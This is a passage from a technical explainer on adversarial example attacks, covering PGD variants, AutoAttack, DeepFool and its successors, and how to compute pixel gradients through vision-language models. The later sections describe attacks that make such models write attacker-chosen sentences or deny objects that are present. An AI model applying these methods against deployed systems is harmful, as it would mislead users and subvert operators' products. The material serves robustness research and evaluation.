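The first attack took more probability from the correct label but spread it over many others, so none of them overtook it. This cannot happen with two classes, because any loss above $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ means that the other class is more probable. With ten classes, the correct label can still be the most probable at any loss up to $\log 10 \approx 2.30$. On an adversarially trained ResNet-18, Liu and colleagues found 190 CIFAR-10 images on which PGD failed and a margin attack succeeded. PGD's versions of these images had a higher cross-entropy loss than the margin attack's, by 0.105 on average. Such cases made up 1.5% to 3% across their settings, so the error is real but modest for these models.

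The margin loss still depends on the scale of the logits, so Croce and Hein divided it by another difference between logits:

$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{z_{\text{wrong}} - z_y}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Here $z_{\text{wrong}}$ is the highest logit among the wrong classes, $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits overall, and DLR stands for difference of logits ratio. If the logits are 10, 6 and 2 and the first class is correct, the loss is −0.5, and multiplying all three logits by 100 does not change it. The formula requires at least three classes and its targeted version requires four, so neither applies to a two-way decision without modification.

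### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein's other change to PGD was an adaptive step size. Their version, Auto-PGD (APGD), starts with a step size of $2\varepsilon$, the full width of the perturbation budget, and may halve it at set checkpoints. In a 100-step run, the checkpoints come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. APGD halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the step size did not change at the last checkpoint and the highest loss has not improved since then. After each halving, it resumes from the image with the highest loss so far.

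In the two-pixel example, an attack with a step size of 0.1 ends up alternating between gains of 1.04 and 1.00, so only half its steps raise the loss. Halving the step size to 0.05 brings no improvement, but halving it again to 0.025 reduces $d_1$ from 0.1 to 0.075 and raises the gain to 1.041, almost the maximum.

APGD also carries over part of each previous step, a technique called momentum. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) credits Dong and colleagues with showing that momentum steadies the direction of an iterative attack and makes it more effective.

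On 43 models trained to resist L-infinity attacks, Croce and Hein compared APGD with PGD at three step sizes, with and without momentum. APGD did better than the best of the six on 32 models with cross-entropy, 37 with the margin loss and 35 with DLR. The averages show that the choice of loss mattered more than the control of the step size:

| Average robust accuracy | Cross-entropy | Margin | DLR |
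|---|---|---|---|
| Most often strongest PGD version | 54.84% | 50.42% | 50.47% |
| APGD | 54.00% | 49.46% | 48.53% |

Some models resist one kind of attack but not another, so Croce and Hein combined four attacks into a fixed test called AutoAttack. Two are versions of APGD, an untargeted one with cross-entropy loss and a targeted one with DLR loss. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes without using gradients and keeps those that help. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. The user sets only the norm and the perturbation budget.

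Targeted attacks can work better than untargeted ones even when the attacker doesn't care which wrong label the model gives. The targeted APGD attack targets the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the original image, one at a time, and any change of label counts as a success. In 35 of 36 comparisons on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, it found more adversarial examples than the untargeted version with five restarts, and the largest difference in robust accuracy was more than 12 percentage points. On MNIST, the untargeted version usually did better.

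Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models with deterministic defences. Robust accuracy was lower than originally reported for all but one model, where the difference was 0.03 percentage points. It was more than 10 points lower for 13 models and more than 30 points lower for eight. For the MIT team's CIFAR-10 network, AutoAttack reduced robust accuracy from the reported 47.04% to 44.04%. The best single attack reduced it to 44.28%, and the combination was slightly stronger because the attacks succeeded on different images.

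Results on other models show why the mixture is needed. On one defence by Pang and colleagues, APGD with cross-entropy left 89.48% of the images correctly classified, while targeted APGD with DLR left none. On another, by Xiao and colleagues, FAB failed on every image the model had originally labelled correctly, but Square Attack brought accuracy down to 20.44%. The conjecture that PGD is about as strong as a gradient attack can be holds up fairly well for the MIT team's own networks, but it fails badly on models where the cross-entropy gradient is uninformative.

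Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and did not claim it was the strongest possible attack. Researchers still use it that way. For example, *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) measures robustness with AutoAttack and calls it a standard.

### Which variants are strongest

Papers that introduce new attacks usually report that they beat earlier ones, but the tests often differ in models, settings and amounts of computation. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony et al., 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks under common conditions, allowing each at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. It recorded the smallest successful perturbation that any attack found for each image, then scored each attack by how close it came to these best results over the whole range of perturbation budgets. An attack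 that matched the best result on every image would score 100%. For fixed-budget attacks such as PGD, the benchmark added a search for the smallest budget at which the attack worked.

In the L-infinity norm, the leading scores were:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| APGD, targeted at several classes | 97.6% | 99.2% |
| APGD | 97.5% | 97.0% |
| Basic iterative method | 94.6% | 98.0% |
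| PDPGD, a 2021 relative of PGD | 90.8% | 98.2% |

FGSM scored 62.9% on CIFAR-10. The basic iterative method did very well for an attack from 2016, which suggests that most of the gain over FGSM comes from repeating the step. No attack that came first in any norm used a fixed step size, and nearly all the leading attacks normalised or projected the gradient so that its length did not determine the step size. Only some used momentum.

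Scores could vary more between implementations of one attack than between different attacks. On ImageNet, the original APGD code, which used cross-entropy by default, scored 39.1%, while the AdvLib library's version, which used DLR, scored 97%. Restarts could also lower the score when computation was limited. In the L1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes to all pixels, APGD's score on CIFAR-10 fell from 90.9% to about 26% in the ART library's version, which made five random starts instead of one and ran out of passes before trying smaller budgets. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) again place APGD among the few consistently strong attacks in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, a summary of the benchmark, and advise practitioners to check an implementation before relying on it.

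Liu and colleagues' SDM is a newer challenger. It first lowers the probability of the correct label, then pushes down competing wrong labels one after another so that the strongest wrong label gains. They attacked ResNet-34 classifiers on CIFAR-10 with an L-infinity budget of 8/255 and 500 steps, and report these success rates:

| Defence | PGD | Margin attack | APGD | SDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
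| Standard adversarial training | 56.55% | 56.28% | 57.28% | 58.79% |
| MART, a variant of it | 48.47% | 53.70% | 49.37% | 54.43% |

SDM's lead over the best rival is 1.5 percentage points in the first row and less than one in the second, where the plain margin attack already beats APGD by more than four. Under an L2 budget, the margin attack did much worse, scoring 48.60% on the MART model against 60.42% for PGD, so it is not a safe replacement on its own. At an L-infinity budget of 16/255, APGD slightly outperformed SDM on the model with standard adversarial training, 92.93% to 92.63%. Liu and colleagues tested their own method, using settings they had chosen by experiment. They describe its performance as comparable to the full AutoAttack, and they got their strongest results by running the two together.

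## DeepFool and the smallest change that alters a decision

Unlike PGD, which requires a preset limit on the size of the perturbation, DeepFool estimates how far an image lies from the nearest point where the model's label changes, and moves the image there. In *DeepFool*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard use that distance to measure a classifier's robustness at the image.

### A linear model with two classes

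The simplest case is a linear score, $f(x) = w^\top x + b$, whose sign decides between two classes. The points where $f(x) = 0$ form the decision boundary, which is a line when there are two inputs and a flat surface when there are more. To reach it from $x$, a perturbation $\delta$ has to cancel the score exactly:

$$w^\top \delta = -f(x)$$

Many perturbations do this. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality states that $|w^\top\delta|$ is at most $\lVert w\rVert_2 \lVert\delta\rVert_2$, so none of them can be shorter than $|f(x)| / \lVert w\rVert_2$. Only a perturbation parallel to $w$ is that short, which gives

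$$\delta = -\frac{f(x)}{\lVert w\rVert_2^2}\, w$$

Geometrically, this is the orthogonal projection of the image onto the boundary, the straight path that meets it at a right angle.

Take $f = 3x_1 + 4x_2 - 5$ at the point (3, 2), where $f = 9 + 8 - 5 = 12$. The weights (3, 4) have an L2 norm of 5, so the boundary $f = 0$ is 12/5 = 2.4 away. The smallest perturbation that reaches it is $-\tfrac{12}{25}(3, 4) = (-1.44, -1.92)$, which moves the point to (1.56, 0.08).

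A score of zero is a tie, so the label may not have changed yet. DeepFool therefore multiplies its final perturbation by 1.02. In the example this overshoot lowers the score to −0.24, just inside the other class.

### Why the L-infinity version divides by an L1 norm

The distance to the boundary is the amount by which the attacker must lower the score, divided by the most that one unit of perturbation can lower it. The divisor depends on the norm used to measure the perturbation. Under the L-infinity norm, one unit allows both inputs to move by 1, which lowers the score by 3 + 4 = 7, the L1 norm of the weights. Under the L2 norm, one unit lowers the score by at most 5. Under the L1 norm, the inputs share one unit of movement, and the attacker does best to apply it all to $x_2$, which lowers the score by 4.

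The norm that measures this largest effect is called the dual norm. The L-infinity and L1 norms are each other's duals, and the L2 norm is its own. Hölder's inequality, which extends Cauchy–Schwarz to other norms, gives the general proof that no smaller perturbation can reach the boundary.

| Norm of the perturbation | Dual norm of (3, 4) | Distance | Smallest perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 5 | 2.4 | (−1.44, −1.92) |
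| L-infinity | 7 | 12/7 ≈ 1.71 | (−1.71, −1.71) |
| L1 | 4 | 3 | (0, −3) |

For a curved model the gradient takes the place of the weights, and the L-infinity step is

$$\delta = -\frac{f(x)}{\lVert\nabla f(x)\rVert_1}\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla f(x)\right)$$

This is an FGSM step with a calculated budget. On the linear example, FGSM also lowers both inputs equally, so it needs the same 1.71 to reach the boundary. With a budget of 1, it would fail because the score would only drop to 5. With a budget of 3, it would succeed but move 75% further than necessary.

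### Curved boundaries

A neural network's boundary is not flat, so one projection rarely lands on it. DeepFool replaces the score with its straight-line approximation at the current point, moves to the boundary of that approximation, and repeats until the label changes:

$$x^{t+1} = x^t - \frac{f(x^t)}{\lVert\nabla f(x^t)\rVert_2^2}\,\nabla f(x^t)$$

With a single input, the DeepFool update reduces to $x - f(x)/f'(x)$, Newton's method for finding where a function equals zero. The steps shrink automatically as the score approaches zero. Multiplying the score by 100 doesn't change the step, since its numerator and denominator both grow by a factor of 10,000. DeepFool therefore avoids the vanishing gradients that can stop PGD with cross-entropy on a very confident model.

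Suppose that $f = x_1 + x_2^2$ and the starting point is (1, 1):

| Step | Point | Score | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 1) | 2 | (1, 2) |
| 1 | (0.6, 0.2) | 0.64 | (1, 0.4) |
| 2 | (0.048, −0.021) | 0.049 | (1, −0.041) |
| 3 | (0.000, −0.019) | 0.000 | (1, −0.037) |

After three steps the score is about four millionths, and the 2% overshoot moves the point across the boundary. Before the overshoot, the perturbation has a length of 1.43. The nearest boundary point, (−0.10, 0.31), is 1.30 away, so DeepFool's perturbation is 10% too long. Each step takes the shortest route from the current point to the approximate boundary, without accounting for the distance from the original image. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledged in *DeepFool* that the method is greedy and may miss the smallest perturbation, but they believed its results came close.

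### Many classes

With more than two classes there is a boundary between the current label and each of the others. DeepFool estimates the distance to every one of them and heads for the nearest. If $y$ is the original label, the estimated L2 distance to class $k$ is

$$d_k = \frac{|z_k - z_y|}{\lVert\nabla z_k - \nabla z_y\rVert_2}$$

The class with the second-highest logit need not be the nearest. Suppose the original label has a logit of 10, class A has 8 and class B has 4. If the gradient difference has length 1 for A and 6 for B, then A is 2 units away and B is 1 unit away. DeepFool steps towards B, then compares all the classes again from the new point, so the class it steps towards can change.

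This comparison requires a gradient for every class at every step, which takes a lot of computation for ImageNet's thousand classes. The CleverHans implementation lets users limit the number of classes it tests.

An image that the model already mislabels needs no perturbation. The 2019 review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* points out that pushing such an image over the nearest boundary might correct the mistake.

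### The 2015 measurements

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared DeepFool with FGSM and the 2013 L-BFGS attack on six networks. They divided the L2 length of each perturbation by the L2 length of the image and averaged the results. Four of the six networks gave these averages, with the time per image in brackets:

| Network and images | DeepFool | FGSM | L-BFGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.20 (110 ms) | 1.0 (20 ms) | 0.25 (over 4 s) |
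| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 0.023 (1,100 ms) | 0.12 (180 ms) | 0.024 (over 50 s) |
| CaffeNet, ImageNet | 0.0027 (510 ms) | 0.035 (50 ms) | not reported |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.0019 (800 ms) | 0.047 (80 ms) | not reported |

DeepFool usually needed fewer than three steps. It matched or slightly improved on L-BFGS in a small fraction of the time. On GoogLeNet, its perturbations were about 25 times smaller than FGSM's but took ten times as long to compute.

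The comparison with FGSM favors DeepFool in two ways. FGSM used one budget per network, set to mislead 90% of the images, even on images that a much smaller perturbation would have flipped, while DeepFool found a separate distance for each image. The L2 norm also favors DeepFool because FGSM changes every pixel value by the full budget. When the researchers repeated the comparison in the L-infinity norm on the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, FGSM's perturbations were two to three times as large as DeepFool's, compared with 3.5 to 5 times in the L2 norm.

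Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also showed that measuring robustness with an inaccurate attack can give misleading results. They fine-tuned the Network in Network model on FGSM images and tracked its robustness with both DeepFool and FGSM. Measured with DeepFool, the model became less robust after the first extra pass through the training data. The FGSM measurements did not show this loss and later overstated the effect of the training.

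Further training on DeepFool images worked better than training on FGSM images. Five extra passes raised measured robustness by about 50% on the MNIST networks and about 40% on Network in Network. Network in Network's error on unaltered test images fell from 11.5% to 11.2%, whereas training on FGSM images raised it to 21.2%. The researchers suspected that FGSM's perturbations were too large and sometimes turned one digit into another. To check, they trained a network on DeepFool perturbations enlarged two and three times, and it became less robust. But they measured the robustness gains with DeepFool, so a network that had only become harder for DeepFool to attack would also have scored well.

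### How far DeepFool overestimates

A perturbation of the smallest possible L2 length ends on the decision boundary and meets it at a right angle. Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2023) tested DeepFool's perturbations for both properties in *SuperDeepFool*. They shortened the perturbations of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images on a ResNet-18, and most still fooled the network until they had lost about a tenth of their length. DeepFool stops at the first point it reaches with a different label, which may lie well beyond the boundary.

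The directions of DeepFool's perturbations were further off. If a perturbation is perpendicular to the decision boundary, the cosine of the angle between it and the gradient at its end is 1. DeepFool averaged 0.89 on the small LeNet but only 0.14 on the ResNet-18, an angle of about 82 degrees. Treating the boundary as flat worked for the networks of 2015 but is much less reliable for deeper ones.

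Robust accuracy computed from DeepFool's distances can therefore be too high. DeepFool also doesn't take a fixed budget into account. If the perturbation it finds exceeds the budget, it returns that perturbation anyway and doesn't search for one that fits.

DeepFool is also untargeted as published. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* states that, unlike most attacks in the library, DeepFool cannot target a chosen class. The projection itself works for any pair of classes, but DeepFool always uses the nearest boundary. In a two-way decision there is only one boundary, so DeepFool always moves the input toward the other class. An attacker could take the same step on the difference between two token logits in a model that replies in text.

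### FAB: staying close to the original image

The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack, or FAB, keeps DeepFool's linear approximation but makes use of the original image throughout. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, project two points onto the approximate boundary at each step, the current image and the original one. The next image is a weighted average of the two projections:

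$$x^{t+1} = (1-a)\,P(x^t) + a\,P(x^0)$$

Here $P$ is the projection and $x^0$ is the original image. The weight $a$ depends on how far each point is from the approximate boundary, and it is capped at 0.1 in most of the tests.

In the curved example, DeepFool moves from (0.6, 0.2) to (0.05, −0.02). Projecting the original point onto the same approximate boundary gives (−0.17, 0.53). The true nearest point lies between these two results, so giving the second projection even a small weight moves the attack toward that point.

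FAB also keeps searching after the label changes. It moves the image a tenth of the way back towards the original and resumes from there, so it can find a series of shorter perturbations. A final search along the line to the original image removes any overshoot. FAB includes the brightness limits in the projection, whereas DeepFool projects first and clips invalid brightness values afterwards, which can pull the image off the approximate boundary.

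Croce and Hein tested six MNIST and CIFAR-10 models at five budgets each. Average robust accuracy, where a lower figure means a stronger attack, was:

| Norm | DeepFool | PGD, 100 starts | FAB, 100 starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 58.81% | 46.07% | 45.47% |
| L2 | 56.10% | 44.94% | 35.57% |

In the worst L2 case, DeepFool's figure was 91.4 percentage points above the best attack's. FAB's large lead over PGD in L2 comes partly from one MNIST model on which PGD failed badly, though FAB mostly stayed ahead when Croce and Hein left that case out. On a reduced version of ImageNet, with ten starts each, PGD was stronger than FAB by 0.9 points in L-infinity and 1.5 in L2.

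FAB covers all five budgets in one run, while PGD needs a separate run for each. On CIFAR-10 with 100 starts, FAB took 12,093 seconds and PGD took 31,900. FAB is also unaffected by the scale of the logits. On one CIFAR-10 defence, it reduced robust accuracy to 0.3%, while PGD with cross-entropy got no lower than 2.5%, even after Croce and Hein rescaled the logits and chose a better step size.

For datasets with many classes, Croce and Hein offer a version of FAB that targets one class at a time, which avoids computing a gradient for every class. It still counts any wrong label as a success, so it is not strictly a targeted attack.

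### Fast minimum-norm: PGD with a moving budget

Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, took a different route. Their attack, FMN, runs PGD while continually changing the budget. Until it finds an adversarial example, it sets the budget using DeepFool's distance estimate:

$$\varepsilon = \lVert\delta\rVert_p + \frac{m}{\lVert\nabla m\rVert_q}$$

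where $m$ is the correct label's lead over the strongest wrong one and $q$ denotes the dual of the norm $p$. Once the label has changed, FMN cuts the budget by a small percentage at each step. If the smaller budget pulls the image back into its original class, FMN raises the budget slightly and tries again. These adjustments shrink over the run, so the image settles near the boundary.

FMN needs the gradient of only one logit difference per step, so it takes less computation than DeepFool or FAB when there are many classes. It has a true targeted version and also works with the L0 norm, which counts changed values. On the MIT team's CIFAR-10 network, it took about 25 milliseconds per query, compared with 85 for FAB. When Pintor and colleagues tuned both attacks separately for each image, the median L-infinity distances on that network were almost equal, at 0.032 for FMN and 0.033 for FAB.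 With one setting for all images, they were 0.034 and 0.038. Much of FMN's advantage in this case comes from depending less on careful tuning. *HO-FMN* (2024) extends the attack by optimising those settings, and starts with an unlimited budget so that it can search freely in its first steps.

### SuperDeepFool: correcting the direction

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues made a smaller change to the original method. SuperDeepFool runs DeepFool until it crosses the boundary, computes the gradient $w$ there, and keeps only the part of the perturbation that points along it:

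$$\delta \leftarrow \frac{\delta^\top w}{\lVert w\rVert_2^2}\,w$$

This makes the perturbation parallel to $w$, as the smallest perturbation must be at its own end point. It may also move the image back into its original class. If it does, DeepFool runs again from the new point. In the curved example, one such round shortens the perturbation from 1.43 to about 1.35. On the ResNet-18, the average cosine rose from 0.14 to 0.72, which still corresponds to an angle of about 44 degrees.

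On ImageNet, the developers report these median L2 distances and numbers of gradient computations for an ordinary ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained one:

| Attack | Ordinary: distance | Gradients | Adversarially trained: distance | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.31 | 23 | 1.36 | 34 |
| FAB | 0.10 | 900 | 0.81 | 900 |
| FMN | 0.10 | 1,000 | 0.82 | 1,000 |
| SuperDeepFool | 0.09 | 37 | 0.80 | 49 |

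The three successors reach nearly the same distances, so SuperDeepFool's main advantage is its speed. It did not always find the smallest perturbation. On a robust MNIST network, an attack called ALMA reached a median distance of 1.26 using 1,000 gradient computations, while SuperDeepFool reached 1.37 using 52. DeepFool's median on the same network was 5.31.

### Independent tests

In the benchmark by Cinà and colleagues, DeepFool came close to the bottom. These are L2 results on five CIFAR-10 models:

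| Attack | Score | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| DDN, the L2 attack on which FMN builds | 92.9% | 278 s |
| APGD | 92.9% | 709 s |
| FMN | 90.8% | 275 s |
| DeepFool, Foolbox library | 40.6% | 21 s |
| DeepFool, ART library | 32.3% | 318 s |

In the L-infinity norm, DeepFool scored 46.8% and FGSM 62.9%, the reverse of their order in 2015. The benchmark searched over budgets, so FGSM was no longer limited to a single budget for all images. Four of the benchmark's five models also had some defence, while those in the original comparison had none.

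FMN was among the five best attacks in the L2 norm on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and in the L-infinity norm on ImageNet. FAB did not reach the top five in any norm. Cinà and colleagues note that its code computes the gradients of two logits separately, which uses up the allowed passes faster. With the same search over budgets, APGD did about as well as the specialised minimum-change attacks, though it took longer than FMN on CIFAR-10. SuperDeepFool was not tested, so the evidence that it is both fast and accurate comes from its developers.

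## How a loss on text reaches the pixels of a vision-language model

FGSM, PGD and DeepFool all need the gradient of a scalar with respect to the pixels. In a classifier, that scalar is computed directly from the logits. A generative VLM produces text, so an attacker must first choose a scalar to represent the text, then compute its gradient through every component between the text and the pixels.

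### Forward and back

Suppose a user shows a VLM a photograph and asks whether it contains a dog. Preprocessing software first resizes the photograph to dimensions that the image encoder accepts, then normalises the pixel values by subtracting a fixed mean and dividing by a fixed standard deviation. The encoder cuts the photograph into small square patches and turns each patch into a vector, which passes through the projector to the language model. If "Yes" has the highest logit of all possible next tokens, the reply begins with "Yes".

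With $R$ for the preprocessing, $E$ for the encoder, $M$ for the projector, $F$ for the language model and $q$ for the question, the logits for the next token are

$$z = F\left(M(E(R(x))),\ q\right)$$

and the chain rule gives the pixel gradient of any loss on those logits:

$$\nabla_x L = J_R^\top J_E^\top J_M^\top J_F^\top \nabla_z L$$

Each $J$ is a table of slopes showing how one component's output changes with its input. Backpropagation works through the product from right to left, starting with the slope of the loss with respect to each logit. It converts these into slopes with respect to the language model's image inputs, then the encoder's output, and finally the pixels. If any factor is zero, the pixel gradient is zero.

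Preprocessing affects the perturbation budget as well as the gradient. If the software divides pixel values by a standard deviation of 0.25, a change of one grey level in the photograph becomes four times as large in the normalised values. An attacker who applies a budget of 4/255 after this step has therefore allowed a change of only one grey level. Resizing can also remove a perturbation. If the software halves an image's width and height by averaging blocks of four pixels, raising two pixels in a block and lowering the other two by the same amount has no effect. A gradient computed through the resizing step avoids such wasted changes, because all four pixels in a block get the same slope. *Steal the Patch Size* (2026) distinguishes VLMs that force every image to one fixed size from those that adapt their resolution to the image and largely preserve the scale of its contents. A perturbation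 computed for one kind may not work after the other's preprocessing.

### What breaks the gradient

Some preprocessing code blocks gradients because it rounds values or runs outside the software that records gradients. The image processor of Qwen2.5-VL, an open model, has this problem. In *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote differentiable versions of its resizing, normalising and patch-merging steps and used them to compute perturbations. They then tested the finished images with the original processor. This test is essential because a perturbation might exploit a quirk of the substitute.

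With the gradient path repaired, ordinary PGD worked. Chen and colleagues took 50 steps within an L-infinity budget of 4/255 to raise the probability of one chosen wrong answer token. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B fell from 72.7% to 10.9% on 150 questions from MMVP, a test of visual perception, and from 56.0% to 18.3% on 100 questions from the broader benchmark MMStar. These errors include wrong answers the attack had not targeted. Random patterns of the same size did little harm. Averaged over 50 of them, the model kept 92% of its correct answers on MMVP and 88% on MMStar.

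Saving the altered image rounds every value to a whole grey level. Rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so Carlini and Wagner left it out of their optimisation and rounded at the end. This slightly weakened their attacks, and where necessary they restored them by adjusting one pixel value at a time. The effect of rounding depends on the size of the perturbation. A shift of 0.3 of a grey level disappears, while an FGSM shift of four grey levels is already a whole number and doesn't change. *Walking on the Edge* (2019) found that rounding had almost no effect on large perturbations but lowered the success of iterative attacks that stop just past the class boundary, because it can move the image back across. *DMS* (2024) proposes using the gradient to choose whether to round each value up or down.

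Large models usually run in 16-bit arithmetic, which can also interfere with an attack. In the common format bfloat16, neighbouring numbers between 0.5 and 1 are 1/256 apart, or about one grey level. If the attacker stores the image in this format, a step of a quarter of a grey level on a bright pixel rounds back to the starting value, no matter how many times the attack repeats it. Storing the pixels in 32 bits and converting only a copy for the model avoids this. Another format, float16, has finer steps but a narrower range, and it rounds anything below about $3 \times 10^{-8}$ to zero. The gradient of the cross-entropy can therefore become zero at a logit gap of only 20 if the software computes the probabilities in float16.

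Computing a gradient takes far more memory than generating a reply, because backpropagation needs the intermediate results of every layer. Large images need even more because they produce more patches. Chen and colleagues had to halve the height and width of every image in V*, a benchmark about small details in large photographs, to fit the computation on their hardware. This discards three-quarters of the pixels, so their V* results measure robustness on shrunken images, in which some of the details may be hard to see even before the attack.

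### A loss on similarity scores

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, is a VLM that doesn't write text. It pairs an image encoder with a text encoder, trained together so that a photograph and its caption get similar vectors. To use it as a classifier, someone writes a description for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and the model picks the description whose vector $u_k$ points most nearly in the same direction as the image's:

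$$s_k = \frac{E(x)^\top u_k}{\lVert E(x)\rVert_2 \lVert u_k\rVert_2} \qquad\qquad z_k = \frac{s_k}{\tau}$$

Here $E(x)$ is a single vector for the whole image, and the temperature $\tau$ is a small constant. If "dog" has a similarity of 0.30, "cat" has 0.25 and the temperature is 0.01, the logits are 30 and 25, and the softmax gives "dog" a probability of 99.3%. But the label flips if the perturbation raises the similarity of "cat" relative to "dog" by just over 0.05.

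The description vectors do not depend on the image, so the attacker computes them once and treats each $z_k$ as an ordinary class logit. FGSM, PGD and DeepFool then work unchanged. With two descriptions, lowering the probability of the original class and raising that of the opposite class again give the same sign step.

*Demonstration of an Adversarial Attack against a Multimodal Vision Language Model* (Thota, Veerla and colleagues, 2024) applies targeted PGD to PLIP, a CLIP-type model for microscope images of diseased tissue. The dataset contained 7,180 image patches of nine tissue types from 50 people with colorectal cancer. Within ten steps, the attack made PLIP assign the chosen wrong label to every image. The paper gives the perturbation budget as 0.3 but doesn't state the pixel scale, so the result shows that the attack works on this kind of model but not how small a perturbation is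 enough.

### A loss on the encoder's output

An attacker can also leave text out altogether. The language model sees the picture only through the encoder's vectors, so changing those vectors changes what it has to describe. One version of the loss moves the encoder's output towards that of another image $x_t$, and the other moves it away from the original:

$$\min_\delta \lVert E(x+\delta) - E(x_t)\rVert_2^2 \qquad\qquad \max_\delta \lVert E(x+\delta) - E(x)\rVert_2^2$$

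In the second version, the gradient is zero at the starting point because the distance from an image to itself is zero, the lowest possible value. The attack therefore has no direction to follow until a tiny amount of random noise is added to the image.

Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, tested both versions on four open VLMs. They drew 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, paired each at random with another as its target, and ran 50 steps with L-infinity budgets of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20 on the 0-to-1 scale. Each VLM then described the altered image in one sentence. A small language model, Granite-4.0-micro, compared that sentence with a description of the target image or the original. The targeted attack succeeded if the sentence matched the target's description, and the untargeted attack succeeded if it differed in meaning from the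 original's.

| Model | Targeted, 0.05 | Targeted, 0.10 | Targeted, 0.20 | Untargeted, 0.05 | Untargeted, 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-Vision-3.2-2B | 41.2% | 47.1% | 45.9% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| FastVLM-7B | 26.4% | 27.7% | 29.5% | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 9.2% | 20.9% | 25.0% | 93.7% | 97.5% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 2.0% | 1.6% | 1.6% | 93.0% | 97.1% |

Changing the model's description was far easier than steering it to a particular subject. But an untargeted attack counted as successful if the main object, idea or action differed from the original, so the success rates include near misses as well as unrelated descriptions. Zini and colleagues report no rate for images with random noise, a baseline that would show how often two descriptions of the same picture count as different without an attack. The budgets are also large, ranging from nearly 13 grey levels to 51, a fifth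 of the brightness range, so their description of the changes as imperceptible needs checking at the upper end.

They take the 2% for Phi-3.5-Vision as a sign of robustness. A weak search could also explain it, since quadrupling the budget did not help the attack at all on that model and hardly helped on FastVLM. They say they used iterative FGSM, but their printed algorithm multiplies the raw gradient by the step size without taking its sign. If their program did the same, small gradients would have kept many perturbations far from the limits of the larger budgets.

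The method's main attraction is that it needs less memory and time than an attack through the whole model. The encoder holds between 1.6% and 18% of the weights in these four models. On an 80 GB graphics processor, attacking the encoder alone used 13–16% of the memory, compared with 44–47% for the whole model. On Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the encoder attack took about 100 seconds, while an attack through the whole model ran for over 20 minutes without success. That failure is weak evidence about whole-model attacks in general. Chen and colleagues attacked the larger Qwen2.5-VL-7B through all its components and usually succeeded in 50 steps, although they only had to raise the probability of one token.

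### A loss on the whole reply

To control the words themselves, an attacker has to include the language model. The obstacle is that the model normally picks one token before computing the next, and picking has no slope. The attacker therefore supplies the entire desired reply $r_1, \dots, r_n$ along with the image and the question. In a single pass, the model computes the probability of each token as though it had already written the ones before it. The probability of the reply is the product of these probabilities, and its logarithm is their sum:

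$$\log P(r \mid x, q) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(r_i \mid x, q, r_1, \dots, r_{i-1})$$

A targeted attack maximises this sum, which is equivalent to minimising the cross-entropy loss for the reply. Using logarithms also prevents a rounding problem. If each of 25 tokens has a probability of 1%, their product is $10^{-50}$, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero, while the sum of their logarithms is about −115, which it can represent.

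A higher sum does not always mean a more successful attack. Suppose the three tokens of a reply have probabilities of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.40, and another token has a probability of 0.55 in the third position. The whole reply has a probability of 0.39, but a model that always writes the most probable token gets the last one wrong. If all three tokens have a probability of 0.6, the reply's probability is only 0.22, yet the same model writes it in full. One wrong token can also make later ones wrong, because the attacker computed their probabilities assuming that every earlier token was correct.

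Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Attention! You Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated*, used the reply's probability to make VLMs write exact sentences. When they tried plain PGD on LLaVA with random pairs of questions and images, it failed to produce the chosen text. They blamed the projection step and the difficulty of an objective that runs through many successive predictions. Their own attack, VMA, avoids projection by writing each pixel value as

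$$x_i^{\text{adv}} = l_i + \sigma(w_i)(u_i - l_i)$$

where $l_i$ and $u_i$ are the lowest and highest values that the budget and the brightness range allow. The function $\sigma$ turns any number $w_i$ into one between 0 and 1, so the attacker can change $w_i$ freely without leaving the budget. VMA updates these numbers with Adam, a standard optimiser that keeps running averages of the gradient and of its square.

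Wang and colleagues tested their attack, VMA, on LLaVA, Qwen2-VL, Phi-3 and DeepSeek-VL, using 500 combinations of five prompts, ten images and ten target texts. The target texts were unrelated to the images; one was the full name of a machine-learning conference. VMA's average success rate was between 89% and 94% on each model. They acknowledge that longer target texts make the task harder.

They also ran a yes-or-no test on 518 photographs, asking each model about an object that was in the picture. Before the attack, the models wrongly denied its presence in 0.3% to 6.7% of cases. After an attack with a budget of 4/255, they denied it in at least 98.97%. An attack on the reply can therefore change a "yes" to a "no" almost every time. The correct answer was always "yes", so the test does not show whether changing a "no" to a "yes" is as easy, or whether an attacked model would have said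 "no" to any question.

### What each loss can control

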